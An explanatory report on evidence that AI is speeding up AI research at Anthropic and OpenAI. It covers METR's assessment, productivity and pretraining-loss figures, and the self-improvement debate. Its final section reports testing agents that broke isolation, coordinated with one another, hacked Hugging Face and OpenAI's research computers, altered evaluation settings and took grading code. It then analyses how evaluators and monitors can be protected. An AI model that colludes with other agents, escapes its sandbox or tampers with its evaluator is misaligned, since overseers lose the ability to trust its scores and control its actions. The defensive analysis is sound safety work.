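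In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), argues that the increase still implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a simple model where code and all other work matter equally, eight times the code and the same amount of other work give √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new lines are padding, the factor falls to 2.

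Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

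In another test, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

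According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI models at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To see whether that lead is shrinking, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better than the researcher roughly 42 percent of the time overall.

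A Claude model judged those suggestions. Claude also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeed, and the reported success rate of 76 percent on the most open-ended tasks is based on those judgments. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a reviewer with the same weights as the author may also share its blind spots, as the two copies in R-Zero did. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, which gives the company a reason to hand over more of the reviewing.

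Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Later that year Anthropic invited METR to examine its data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

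Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Analysis | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
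| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, one simple reading is that AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but much less sure about the 80 percent. It thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the first months of the acceleration.

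These figures apply to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon be able to. METR also did not see a shortage of computing power or data holding progress back.

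Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say how much Anthropic had removed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

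METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

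The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought they might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

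### Why doubling progress may take ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods, so if training runs are growing no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.

Finding better methods also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic model in which the two matter equally:

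rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The model still explains how engineers could feel ten times faster at a company whose models improve only twice as fast. It also suggests that getting more out of each experiment, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, could matter more than writing code faster.

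In Cotra's naive extrapolation, faster progress leads to better AI, which speeds up progress further, and superintelligence arrives within a year. This is the feedback Good described in 1965. But a doubled rate of progress isn't yet evidence that the rate will keep rising, and METR's estimate covers one year at one company.

### No control group and several causes

Nobody can run the ideal test of AI's effect, which would compare two identical companies when only one uses AI, and even small experiments have become difficult. In early 2025, a controlled trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for returning developers and 4 percent less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true benefit could be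 much larger, because the trial lost some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

Surveys avoid that problem, but people may misjudge their own gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work about three times faster and increased its value by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had doubts about even the lower figures. That month, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, and concluded that the survey's results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

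Company-wide trends include everyone's work, but they also mix several causes. One alternative explanation comes from nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and was still going when METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's pace of progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first jump, so the same change in training, made a year later, may have caused the second.

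Epoch AI has also found the earlier acceleration hard to explain, because companies made several related changes within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer each question and trained them to write out their reasoning. One index showed no acceleration, possibly because its tests allow only five attempts and no tools.

Another commenter, dprkay (2026), had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph. According to *dprkay's Shortform*, the data fit quite well with a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, AI may still be speeding up the work, but part of the gain came from a single increase in model size.

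METR's estimate already allows for other causes in late 2025. METR claims that AI explains most of why progress was still fast a year later, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that. Readers therefore can't check the evidence that is supposed to count against nostalgebraist's explanation. A good test would be whether Anthropic's progress keeps speeding up once its new training methods are no longer new. A one-off change in method would raise the rate of progress once, whereas help from increasingly capable AI should keep raising it.

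### OpenAI's goals and its record of pretraining loss

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail completely at these goals. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

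Pachocki also published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on samples of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki accepted that publishing the record would give competitors useful information, but thought companies urgently needed shared safety measures.

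*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

This is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits both this explanation and the date of the break. Commenters can't rule out help from AI, but gw thinks anyone who credits AI should first show that the ordinary explanation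 fails.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came mostly from later reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and raised the same problem. Two capability indices don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next piece of text without a matching gain on tasks that require many steps.

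### Whether this counts as self-improvement

One objection to calling this AI self-improvement is that the thing improving itself is a company with thousands of employees. When Claude speeds up a training program, the Claude that made the edit does not change. Anthropic's engineers later train another model, using data and chips that came from many other people, and decide whether to release it.

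Yudkowsky and Herreshoff counted building a successor and modifying oneself as much the same thing, so they would not have objected to the change of model. People's involvement matters more. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the improver I at Anthropic consists of Claude and the staff who direct it. That improver changes between rounds, so the process is recursive, but people supply its goals and choose its acceptance rule. Calling the process self-improvement makes it easy to overlook those decisions and who is responsible for the result.

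Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different case for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

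Anthropic's evidence supports part of this. Most of its impressive results come from tasks with clear scores, and as coding has become faster, human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. But an AI company can reorganise its own work much faster than a hospital or a court, so institutional limits may slow AI's effects on society much more than they slow the development of the next model.

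### Agents that reached the evaluator

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking abilities when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI says that on 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to get into the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

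These agents weren't trying to improve an AI system, and nothing suggests that they changed their own weights. But companies use evaluations like these to decide which models and changes to keep. If an agent can alter their settings, a bad change can pass without the agent disguising its behaviour. Rescoring and rollback, which removed most unsafe programs in the permission experiments, would then rely on scores that the agent had influenced.

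Large numbers of agents make this harder to prevent. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way to reach the evaluator. If 1,200 agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. If they can share what they find, all of them can then use the method that worked. Testing a single agent, or even a hundred separately, could easily miss the problem.

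An instruction to leave the tests alone is therefore too weak a safeguard. The coding agent's evaluator should run on machines where the agent has no account, and people should rescore any version with a clean copy of the evaluator before accepting it. The channels between agents need the same protection, because an agent without access could use what another has found. Monitoring helps, but it can fail too. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and they found new vulnerabilities both times.

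Keeping the evaluator separate from the agents is also hard when agents write most of a company's software. The evaluator needs updates, and using an agent may well be the quickest way to make them. An agent with no access to the machine that runs the tests can still affect them if it writes the code that people install there. To maintain the separation, the company has to control who writes and reviews the evaluator's code, even when human review is already slowing down the rest of its work.
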